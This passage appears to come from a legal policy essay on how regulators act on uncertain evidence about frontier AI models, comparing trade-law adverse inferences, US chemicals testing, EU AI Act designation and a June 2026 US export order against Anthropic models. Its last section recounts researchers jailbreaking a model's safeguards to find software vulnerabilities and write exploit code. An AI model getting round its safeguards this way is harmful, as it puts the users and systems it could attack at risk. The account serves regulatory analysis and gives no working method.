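In the earlier example, a suspension needed a probability of 20 percent and a ban needed 60 percent. If half of developers had no test results, a developer's silence would justify neither. If only a tenth had none, silence would justify a suspension, and if only one in a hundred had none, it would justify a ban. The exact figures depend on the invented distribution, but silence is stronger evidence whenever fewer developers lack results. A duty to test strengthens this evidence because fewer developers can then plausibly claim to have none.

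The tester's letter has the same effect for one company. The attorney general may doubt the tester's account of how well the model did, but if the letter gives the name and date of the test, it is good evidence that results exist. The company then has a harder time passing as a developer that never tested for the capability.

Silence is weaker evidence of danger if disclosure has other drawbacks for the developer. Suppose every developer has results, but publishing them would give away trade secrets, which each developer considers as bad as looking 0.1 more dangerous. Developers above 0.8 then stay silent, and their average is 0.9. If giving away the secrets is as bad as looking 0.3 more dangerous, developers above 0.4 stay silent, and their average is 0.7. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers disclose selectively when some of what they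 know is commercially sensitive. A company may also stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants, as the post on CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses. For example, a high hacking score could attract customers who sell security software and alarm the attorney general.

A duty to report bad news reverses what a regulator should infer from silence. If the law required developers to report every crossing, and 90 percent of those with a model over the threshold obeyed, a developer's silence would lower the probability of a crossing from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If only 30 percent obeyed, the probability would fall only to about 7 percent. Before drawing conclusions from silence, a regulator therefore has to ask what an honest company in the same position would have said.

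### How trade officials decide on an incomplete file

Trade officials have long experience of making decisions without the other side's records. A government may charge an antidumping duty on imports that a foreign company sells below their normal value, usually the price in its home market. The duty reflects the gap between the two prices, and the exporter holds the figures needed to calculate it. In the United States the Department of Commerce sends out questionnaires but has no subpoena power, as the Federal Circuit's *Oman Fasteners, LLC v. United States* (2025) points out. (The Federal Circuit is the federal appeals court that hears these cases.)

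Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement (formally the *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*) lets officials base their decisions on the "facts available" if a company refuses access to necessary information, fails to supply it within a reasonable period or significantly impedes the investigation. Under Annex II, officials who use secondary sources should, where practicable, check them against independent ones, such as published price lists and customs returns. Under the agreement, a company that withholds information may get a less favourable result than if it had cooperated.

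Under the U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, whenever necessary information is missing, the Commerce Department fills the gap from other sources, even if nobody is to blame. It may draw an adverse inference, choosing available facts that count against the company, only if the company did not act "to the best of its ability" to comply with a request. These facts may come from the petition (the domestic producers' complaint that started the case), earlier findings or anything else on file. If Commerce relies on secondary information such as the petition, it generally has to corroborate that information from independent sources as far as practicable.

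The Federal Circuit set the limit on adverse inferences in *Martino v United States* (2000), which lawyers call De Cecco after the Italian pasta maker that brought it. De Cecco had not fully cooperated, so Commerce gave it a rate of 46.67 percent, the average of the margins alleged by its American competitors. Commerce's investigation of the other pasta makers had discredited that figure, so the court instead upheld a rate of 24.31 percent, the highest Commerce had verified for a company that did cooperate.

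The court held that an adverse rate must be a "reasonably accurate estimate" of the company's real one, with something added to deter others from withholding information. Ten years later, in *Gallant Ocean (Thailand) Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied this test to a shrimp exporter that had ignored two requests for information. Commerce had set its rate at 57.64 percent, although the exporters that cooperated had rates between 2.58 and 10.75 percent. The judges rejected the rate because no evidence on file connected it to Gallant and because it was far higher than deterrence required. They contrasted this with an earlier case in which they had accepted a rate of 30.95 percent because the company had made a sale at exactly that margin.

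Congress loosened the limit in 2015. Under the U.S. Code, Commerce no longer has to estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated, or show that the rate it uses reflects the company's "commercial reality". It may also choose the highest rate available. A court summary of the De Cecco test is out of date unless it mentions this amendment.

Commerce soon tested the limits of the new wording. Oman Fasteners, a maker of steel nails, completed a filing 16 minutes late. Commerce rejected the filing five weeks later and raised the company's rate from 1.65 to 154.33 percent, the highest figure in a 2014 petition. It argued that the statute no longer required any link to commercial reality. The trade court called the result a "draconian sanction" and blocked it. The Federal Circuit upheld the injunction and, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, held that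 Commerce had abused its discretion.

Courts also consider fault. In *BMW of N. Am. LLC v. United States*, the appeals court agreed that Commerce could draw an adverse inference, but sent the case back for a decision on whether the rate was unduly punitive given how far BMW was at fault. The court still upheld a rate as high as 78.17 percent for another nail exporter, which had not corrected records that it admitted were incomplete. Trade Law Daily (2024) reports that two sales by a different company supported the figure.

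### An adverse inference about a model

AI law would benefit from distinguishing between filling a gap in the evidence and drawing an adverse inference. If a developer cannot know an answer, or loses a log through no fault of its own, the regulator should only fill the gap. If a developer refuses to provide information, the regulator has grounds to choose the less favourable of two plausible readings.

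For example, the earlier outside estimate of training compute ranged from about 3 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations. If the company refused to give its own count, a regulator with a power like Commerce's could adopt the top of that range and treat California's threshold of 10^26 as crossed. If the regulator instead picked 10^27 to frighten the company, it would repeat Commerce's mistake with the shrimp exporter.

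Even so, Commerce chooses among facts it already has. A company's refusal is only indirect evidence about its model, so it would be a poor basis for reasonable suspicion if nothing else suggested that the model had the ability. Combined with the tester's letter, an unexplained refusal could reasonably turn suspicion into belief, because the attorney general would have a specific account of a successful attack that the company had passed up an easy chance to rebut.

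In trade law, a regulator can deter companies from withholding information by setting a duty slightly too high. A regulator can't add a similar margin to a finding about a capability threshold, because a model is either over the threshold or not. If the worst inference the regulator can draw is that the model is over the threshold, a company whose model is over it loses nothing by staying silent and has less incentive to cooperate. The law therefore needs a separate penalty for refusing to provide information.

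An AI regulator would also find comparison harder. Commerce sent its questionnaire to 145 Thai companies and more than a dozen answered in time, so it had plenty of ordinary shrimp exporters to compare with Gallant. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the one that refuses to answer may be the furthest ahead.

Mistakes about duties are also easier to reverse. Importers pay a deposit when the goods arrive, and the government refunds any excess with interest once it sets the final rate. A company can't recover the months its product spent off the market. But the difference is one of degree, because the trade court accepted that deposits at 154.33 percent would do Oman Fasteners irreparable harm.

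### The trap in US chemicals law

Commerce can at least start from a petition, but a regulator under American chemicals law could have almost nothing on file. Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act originally told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require testing of a chemical if it "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, existing data were insufficient, and testing was necessary to produce more. The EPA therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could demand the data that would show the risk, which made it hardest to require testing of the chemicals that had been studied least.

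In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the D.C. Circuit decided how much evidence of risk the EPA needed. The chemical at issue was 2-ethylhexanoic acid, which manufacturers use up entirely in making other products. Studies suggested that the acid or related chemicals could damage the livers of test animals, cause tumours and harm fetuses. The EPA was concerned about skin contact among roughly 400 workers. The industry replied that the workers wore gloves, and it commissioned a survey to prove it. It argued that the EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not, and that after the survey the agency needed direct evidence that workers had touched the chemical.

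The judges rejected both arguments. Another section of the act let the EPA regulate a chemical that "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, but Congress had chosen the weaker words "may present" for testing. The EPA therefore needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting" a risk to require tests. It could infer exposure from how companies made and used the chemical, and it had to rebut the industry's evidence only if that evidence made the chance of exposure merely theoretical.

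This standard is close to reasonable suspicion, and it supports a lower standard for demanding information than for restricting a product. Another appeals court reached a similar result the same year, when it upheld an EPA order to test a group of chemicals. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988) describes how the EPA had grounds for concern about these chemicals but too little evidence to regulate them.

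These rulings lessened the problem, but the process remained slow. A committee of government scientists recommended 2-ethylhexanoic acid for testing in May 1984. The EPA issued its final rule in November 1986 and received the last results in June 1988, four years after the recommendation, even though it won the case. It fared worse with mesityl oxide, whose testing it proposed in July 1983. The agency estimated that the tests would cost between $1.9 million and $2.8 million, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1987). Environmental Law Reporter's *Shell Chem. Co. v. EPA* (1987) explains that a court put the rule on hold in August 1987 so that the EPA could gather more facts, because the two sides disagreed about whether use of the chemical was rising or falling. AI developers would release several generations of models during a four-year delay.

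The EPA had ways around the problem. In the early 1980s it announced that it would negotiate voluntary test programmes with industry where possible instead of issuing rules, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. This works only while companies are willing. Section 4 also let the EPA require testing based on how much of a chemical companies produced and how much reached people or the environment, without finding that it might be toxic. A court generally upheld the EPA's use of this provision for cumene, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990). Compute and spending thresholds work the same way in AI law, because a regulator can apply them without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

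Congress went further when it reformed the act in 2016. The EPA may now order testing when it needs the information for certain purposes, such as evaluating a chemical's risk, without first finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable one. Issuing an order also avoids the long procedure for making a rule. The agency still has to justify the order, and companies do sue. The Vinyl Institute (2023), a trade association, challenged an order that the EPA had issued the previous year.

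By contrast, the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, generally requires a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it, with data on its properties, before putting it on the market. This principle is called "no data, no market". The regulator does not need any suspicion to require the data, and if data are missing, the company that could have supplied them bears the consequences.

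An AI version might forbid the release of a frontier model until its developer had filed the results of certain tests. This would work well against developers that refuse to provide data or never ran the tests. It would also impose costs on the developers of harmless models, though this is easier to defend for a handful of rich companies than for thousands of chemical firms. Legislators would have to require specific tests rather than definite answers, or they would ban every model that raises a question nobody can settle. The rule would also have to cover internal use. The company in the tester's case has not released anything, so a rule tied to release would not yet require it to file any data.

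### What a company may refuse to hand over

A company sometimes has a legal right to stay silent, and when it does, a regulator should not hold its silence against it. The leading European case is Orkem (1989), which arose from a competition investigation. The European Court of Justice held that the European Commission could make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers helped to prove an infringement. But the Commission could not force the company to give answers that amounted to admitting the infringement, which the Commission had to prove.

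By analogy, a regulator could ask an AI developer which version of a model it tested in March, how many attempts it made and where the logs are, but could not compel it to say whether it broke its own safety framework. This limit matters more for punishing a company than for classifying its model, because having a capable model is not in itself an offence under SB 53. A company that confirms the network attack therefore admits a fact about its model but no wrongdoing. In the United States, companies cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, though an individual engineer can.

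Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who reads a document than to withhold it from the regulator. Exporters answering American trade officials already mark the confidential passages and file a second, public version without them, as Oman Fasteners did the day after its late filing. A developer could likewise send its full test logs to the regulator and publish a redacted summary. If a company still refuses after the regulator offers this protection, it has lost its best excuse, so its silence is stronger evidence against it.

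Security concerns deserve more weight. The logs of a successful attack may contain working instructions for repeating it, and a government office holding the weights of several frontier models would attract spies. The regulator can often avoid these risks by sending its experts to the company or having them run tests on the company's own servers. The Illinois auditor, similarly, may have to read documents on the developer's premises. A developer that declines to send its weights but offers supervised access has not withheld anything important. If it refuses both, the regulator should ask what risk supervised access would create.

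### Making concealment harder

The most obvious remedy is to fine companies for false answers, as the EU does under its AI Act. Whether a fine deters lying depends heavily on the chance of discovery. Suppose an honest answer would lead to a restriction that costs the company $1 billion, and a lie has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. If it is discovered, the company faces both the restriction and the fine. Lying is then profitable on average unless the fine is at least $9 billion. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, a fine of $1 billion is enough.

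SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny by comparison, although a company caught lying would probably also face lawsuits and lose customers. No legislature is likely to set a fine of $9 billion for a misleading letter. Raising the chance of discovery would be more realistic, and the other remedies do this.

A duty to preserve records should probably come first, because auditors and courts can check only what still exists. The company would have to keep its logs, prompts, grading rules and the version of the model it tested. This duty has to start before anyone asks questions, since a company that routinely deletes its logs after a month can truthfully say it has none. SB 53's five-year retention rule for redacted documents does not cover test results that never appeared in those documents. Developers could also register each important test before running it, so that a regulator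 that received ten failures could look up how many batches the company had planned.

Independent auditors are the best remedy for selective disclosure if their job includes checking that the list of tests is complete. An auditor who confirms that the ten failures happened has not ruled out that the developer ran four other batches. The Illinois audit could provide some of this checking, although it covers only compliance with the act. Auditors also need to be free to report what they find, and METR was not entirely free to do so when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

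Whistleblowers can reveal a test that the company has left out of every document. But SB 53's protection covers only employees who work on catastrophic risks, so an engineer in another department who notices that someone has deleted a month of test logs would have to rely on other laws.

Regulators should not depend too much on leaks, though. If they expect someone to always speak up, a company whose staff stay quiet will look safer than it is, and managers will gain more from keeping bad results within a small team. A legislature that protects whistleblowers therefore still needs to require developers to test their models and keep the results.

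## How the European Union moves from suspicion to designation

The European Commission, unlike California's attorney general, can formally decide that a particular AI model belongs to a regulated class. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can open an inquiry into a model on suspicion alone, but it must conclude that the model meets the act's criteria before designating it.

The regulated class consists of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly those so capable or widely used that they could cause serious harm across the EU. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (a "provider") has duties concerning documentation, copyright and training data. If the model is in the regulated class, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

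The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but kept the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The table sets out the current procedure.

| Step | Trigger | Standard | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption (Article 51) | Training compute above 10^25 operations | None beyond the count | Compute records | The law presumes high-impact capabilities |
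| Notification (Article 52) | The model has high-impact capabilities, or the provider learns that it will | None stated | Information showing that the condition is met | The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks |
| Rebuttal (Article 52) | The provider sends arguments with its notification | "Sufficiently substantiated" | The model's specific characteristics | The model leaves the class if the provider succeeds |
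| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel has a concern | "Reason to suspect" | Facts and reasons in a written alert | The Commission may investigate |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission is checking compliance | Necessity | Documents and answers | The provider must reply |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Documents are insufficient, or a classified model may pose systemic risks | No stated level of suspicion | Tests of the model itself | Findings that can support later steps |
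| Designation (Articles 51 and 52) | The Commission's own initiative or an alert | A conclusion, with no named standard of proof | Annex XIII criteria | The extra duties apply |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate | For risk mitigation, "serious and substantiated concern" | For risk mitigation, an evaluation | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
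| Fine (Article 101) | An infringement or a failure to cooperate | A finding of intent or negligence | The case file and the provider's reply | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How the presumption moves the work to the provider

Under *Article 51* of the amended EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

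The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than the threshold has these capabilities. The Commission then needs to establish only how much compute was used, and the provider must produce the evidence about what the model can do. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A developer that plans a training run above the threshold may therefore have to give notice before the model exists.

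The provider can attach arguments that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are too weak and the provider has not shown that the model presents no systemic risks, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays classified as having systemic risk.

Suppose two models have the same test results, and the evidence about systemic risk is evenly balanced for both. One took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and the other took 9 × 10^24. The larger model stays in the systemic-risk class because its provider has not demonstrated that the model is free of systemic risk. The smaller one stays out because the Commission has not shown that it belongs there. The presumption matters most when the evidence is this evenly balanced.

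According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects a provider to base its rebuttal on the model's capabilities. A company might show that an expensive training run went badly and produced a mediocre model. It would need tests that can rule out capabilities, not just a few failed attempts to elicit them. An argument that the company guards the model well fits the wording less closely, because safeguards are not obviously a characteristic of the model.

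### TikTok's attempt to rebut a presumption

The closest decided case comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. According to LexBlog, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run an important gateway service between businesses and users, and have an entrenched and durable position. The DMA presumes that a company meets these conditions if it exceeds thresholds for size and number of users. As under the AI Act, the company can submit "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that it is an exception.

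The Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in September 2023. ByteDance replied that TikTok had not yet achieved an entrenched and durable position, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Hearing* (2026). The EU General Court (2024) dismissed ByteDance's challenge. The case took eight months even under an expedited procedure (Lawyers Week, *EGC. Digital Markets Act*, 2024).

ByteDance's appeal is partly about how much a company must show to rebut a presumption. The company told the judges in May 2026 that it only had to "call into question" its status, not prove it wrong (Crofts, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, 2026). The Commission disputes that ByteDance "manifestly" did so. The case is before the Grand Chamber, a large panel of the Court of Justice (The Next Web, *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper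 status*, 2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

A victory for ByteDance would encourage AI providers but might not help them much. The DMA lets the Commission reject arguments that do not manifestly call the presumption into question, and it provides for a market investigation if they do. The AI Act has neither rule and requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks, which sounds closer to disproving the presumption.

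An AI provider with a large but weak model may have much better evidence for its rebuttal than ByteDance had for TikTok. A platform's size and number of users are fairly direct evidence of its importance in the market, whereas training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do.

### How suspicion opens an inquiry

When no presumption applies to a model, the procedure may start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

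Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. "Reason to suspect" closely resembles the reasonable suspicion standard in the police cases, so specific facts about one model should be enough for an alert.

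An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", once the Commission has informed the AI Board, which represents the member states. The alert doesn't itself classify the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, from the act's preamble, describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that "should possibly be classified" as having systemic risk.

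The Commission can also investigate without an alert. *Article 91* lets it demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Unlike regulators under American chemicals law, it does not have to suspect anything first. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work, if the request is proportionate.

If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office may test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows such an evaluation either to check whether the provider complies with the act or to investigate the systemic risks of models "with systemic risk". A model not classified as having systemic risk does not fit the second purpose, so the AI Office would probably have to argue that it is checking compliance with the duty to notify. That argument is reasonable because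 providers must report a model with high-impact capabilities regardless of how much compute was used to train it, but a provider could contest it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the details of testing. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. It may also have to switch off any logging of what the Commission does, which would make it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

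This access lets the AI Office avoid several weaknesses of outside testing, such as safeguards that hide what a model can do. Under the regulation, the Commission must also consider an outside expert's ties to AI providers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months, before appointing the expert.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone is not enough, because providers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. The proposed remedy is a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This is a real problem for evidence that the provider supplies, such as a reassuring summary of its tests. It is less serious when the AI Office runs its own tests, although the Office must then make and defend the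 same choices.

### What the Commission must conclude

The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the act when it designates a model that the presumption does not cover. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters (the model's weights), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output the model handles. If the Commission lacks a compute count, it can use a combination of other indicators, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training.

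The annex also covers results on benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A very popular model could therefore qualify partly because of its reach, even if its test results are unremarkable.

The annex gives no minimum score and no weight for any criterion. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" and allows designation "if it is found" that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those captured by the compute threshold.

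The act names no standard of proof for that finding, but its wording requires more than suspicion. Article 51, on designation, requires that the model "has" equivalent capabilities or impact, while Article 90, on alerts, requires only a reason to suspect. Legislators presumably intended a higher standard for designation.

It is harder to say whether reasonable belief would be enough or whether the Commission must find that the model more likely than not meets the criteria. The case for the lower standard is that a mistaken designation does far less harm than a mistaken ban. Designation mainly obliges the provider to test the model and manage its risks, and it leaves the model on the market.

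However, the higher standard seems the better reading. A rule that a model "has" certain capabilities most naturally calls for a finding that it probably has them. The presumption would also lose much of its purpose if the Commission could designate models below the threshold on weak evidence. No EU court appears to have settled the question.

The standard of proof may protect providers less than they hope, because it applies most clearly to facts, such as how many operations the training took or how many businesses use the model. Officials must also judge whether those facts amount to "equivalent" capabilities, and two officials who agree on every fact could still reach different conclusions.

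A provider also has fewer written safeguards against designation than against a fine. The implementing regulation gives a provider facing a fine access to the file and at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The regulation sets no similar timetable for designation, so the provider would have to rely on the general EU right to be heard before an adverse decision.

After designation, the provider must wait at least six months before it can ask for a reassessment, and it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons". The Commission must take the request into account but may decide not to reassess the model.

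### Measures and fines

Designation leaves the model on the market. To change how a provider develops or sells it, the Commission must use Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". This standard is higher than the panel's reason to suspect, because the Commission must evaluate the model first, but the concern need not be proved.

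The article sets no comparable condition for the harshest measures. The Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", with no explicit requirement for an evaluation. This seems backwards, because a ban generally needs stronger evidence than a milder measure. The Commission could partly correct this by rarely treating withdrawal as appropriate without an evaluation. A provider may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

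The implementing regulation adds a faster route. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a "prima facie finding" that the provider has infringed the act, so a dangerous capability is not enough if the provider has obeyed every rule. Providers may object that the Commission created this power under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, which do not mention interim measures.

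The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a "request" under these articles, so the word is misleading. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for infringing the act, denying access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In each case, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

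These fines are far larger than California's but might still not deter a company determined to lie. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. By the earlier calculation, lying to avoid a restriction that costs €1 billion would still save money on average unless the chance of discovery was above 62.5 percent. The power to inspect the model is therefore probably a more important deterrent than the fine.

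### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

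Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set, about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties.

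The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", but the provider probably has to answer it all the same. Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to supply the information requested, and Article 101 allows a fine if they do not. Mondaq reports that a different rule applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, for which companies do not have to answer a "simple" request.

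The scientific panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, the first in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By early December the panel had apparently issued no public alert, and the Commission had announced no designation under the AI Act. There was also no sign of a public dispute over whether a particular model belonged in the class. Models above the compute threshold enter the class without a designation, so it may still have members.

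The Commission designated ChatGPT in August, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* explains that the Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The decision required a user count and a judgement that ChatGPT is a search engine, but no finding about what its models can do.

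The AI Office may get more direct access to the evidence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, and Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Staff who work alongside developers could see planned tests and failed runs that never appear in a summary.

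### A model just under the line

Suppose a provider reports that it trained a model with 9.5 × 10^24 operations, 5 percent below the threshold. The provider has not notified the Commission. On public benchmarks, the model scores about as well as the best models in the world.

The presumption doesn't apply at the reported compute, but the model may still be in the class. A model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities by definition, and its provider should have notified the Commission regardless of compute. The top scores on many benchmarks are close together, but that matters less here than it would in deciding which model is best, because the model only has to match the leaders. The provider can still argue that public benchmarks measure a narrow set of skills, or that the answers had leaked into the training data.

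The scientific panel could send an alert at this point. High scores on several demanding benchmarks are specific facts about this model, and together with the reported compute they give the panel reason to suspect that it belongs in the class. This evidence would not be enough to justify designation, since nobody has yet checked the scores or considered most of the criteria in Annex XIII.

Next, the Commission could ask for the training logs and an explanation of how the provider counted compute. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, as well as initial training. If the provider's figure of 9.5 × 10^24 covered only initial training, and the other work took 10 percent of all the compute, the true total would be 9.5 × 10^24 divided by 0.9, or about 1.06 × 10^25. Any share above 5 percent would put the model over the 10^25 threshold.

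If the logs show such a total, the presumption applies and the provider has missed the notification deadline. The Commission could designate the model on the ground that it had received no notification, and could fine the provider if the failure to notify was at least negligent. The provider could still try to rebut the presumption, but Article 52 provides for those arguments to be submitted with the notification, which the provider never sent.

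The provider might instead refuse to hand over the logs. The Commission could fine it, and might reasonably adopt the higher of two plausible compute estimates, much as American trade officials can choose less favourable figures for exporters who withhold information. But the AI Act does not expressly let the Commission choose the higher estimate, so testing the model would be safer.

If the logs confirm 9.5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission itself has to show that the model qualifies for designation. The AI Office could evaluate the model to check whether the provider should have notified it, using new questions, good tools and a version without safeguards. If the model matches the leading models on most tasks, works for long periods without help and already has 15,000 business users in the EU, the Commission would have solid grounds to designate it. If the model does much worse on the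 new questions than on the public ones, the leaked answers probably explain its public scores, and the suspicion that justified the inquiry loses most of its support.

The evaluation might also give mixed results, with the model equal to the leading models at programming but well behind them in science. If the Commission cannot conclude that the model's capabilities or impact match theirs overall, it is not allowed to designate the model on suspicion alone. It can request more information, run further tests or look again when the provider releases a new version.

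Once the Commission designates the model, the provider has to meet the extra duties, and the AI Office can investigate the model's systemic risks directly. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request mitigation measures. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and its best new argument might be that rival models have improved so much that its own no longer matches them.

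## Emergency restrictions on a model, in practice and in proposed laws

A provider can anticipate most steps in the EU's procedure. In June 2026 the US government used an export law to cut off access to two frontier models on a Friday evening. Lawmakers in Washington and London have since proposed powers designed for AI models, with differing standards of evidence and limits on how long an order may last.

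### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.1 versions. Fable 5 was open to anyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

That Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes his order, which required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic could not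 reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later, Lutnick relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

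The June order was an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for exports that would not otherwise need one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence where it sees a risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

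Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers this use of both powers new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to bring remote access under these controls, which suggests that current law does not cover it. Commerce had also never used the military intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

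Under the text published by BIS, the bureau may require a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence. This standard combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and leaves both judgements to officials. It sets no capability threshold and does not specify how strong the evidence must be. An official who thinks the possible harm is enormous could find even a remote chance of it unacceptable, without having to show reasonable grounds for thinking that diversion is likely.

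### What the government knew

Reuters, which saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, reports that officials were worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said the same day that it had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of that evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government issued the order after learning of their report.

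Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. If these results are right, the Amazon report was weak evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new, because testing a much weaker model would have led to nearly the same report. In terms of the earlier example, the report's likelihood ratio was close to one. The report did prove that somebody could bypass a safeguard, which is a reason to look for worse bypasses.

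By analogy with the police cases, the government had reasonable grounds to suspect a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. It had specific facts about the model from Amazon, which had no obvious wish to harm the model because it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. But the regulation concerns diversion to military intelligence, and the public account of Amazon's report mentions no connection to a foreign intelligence service.

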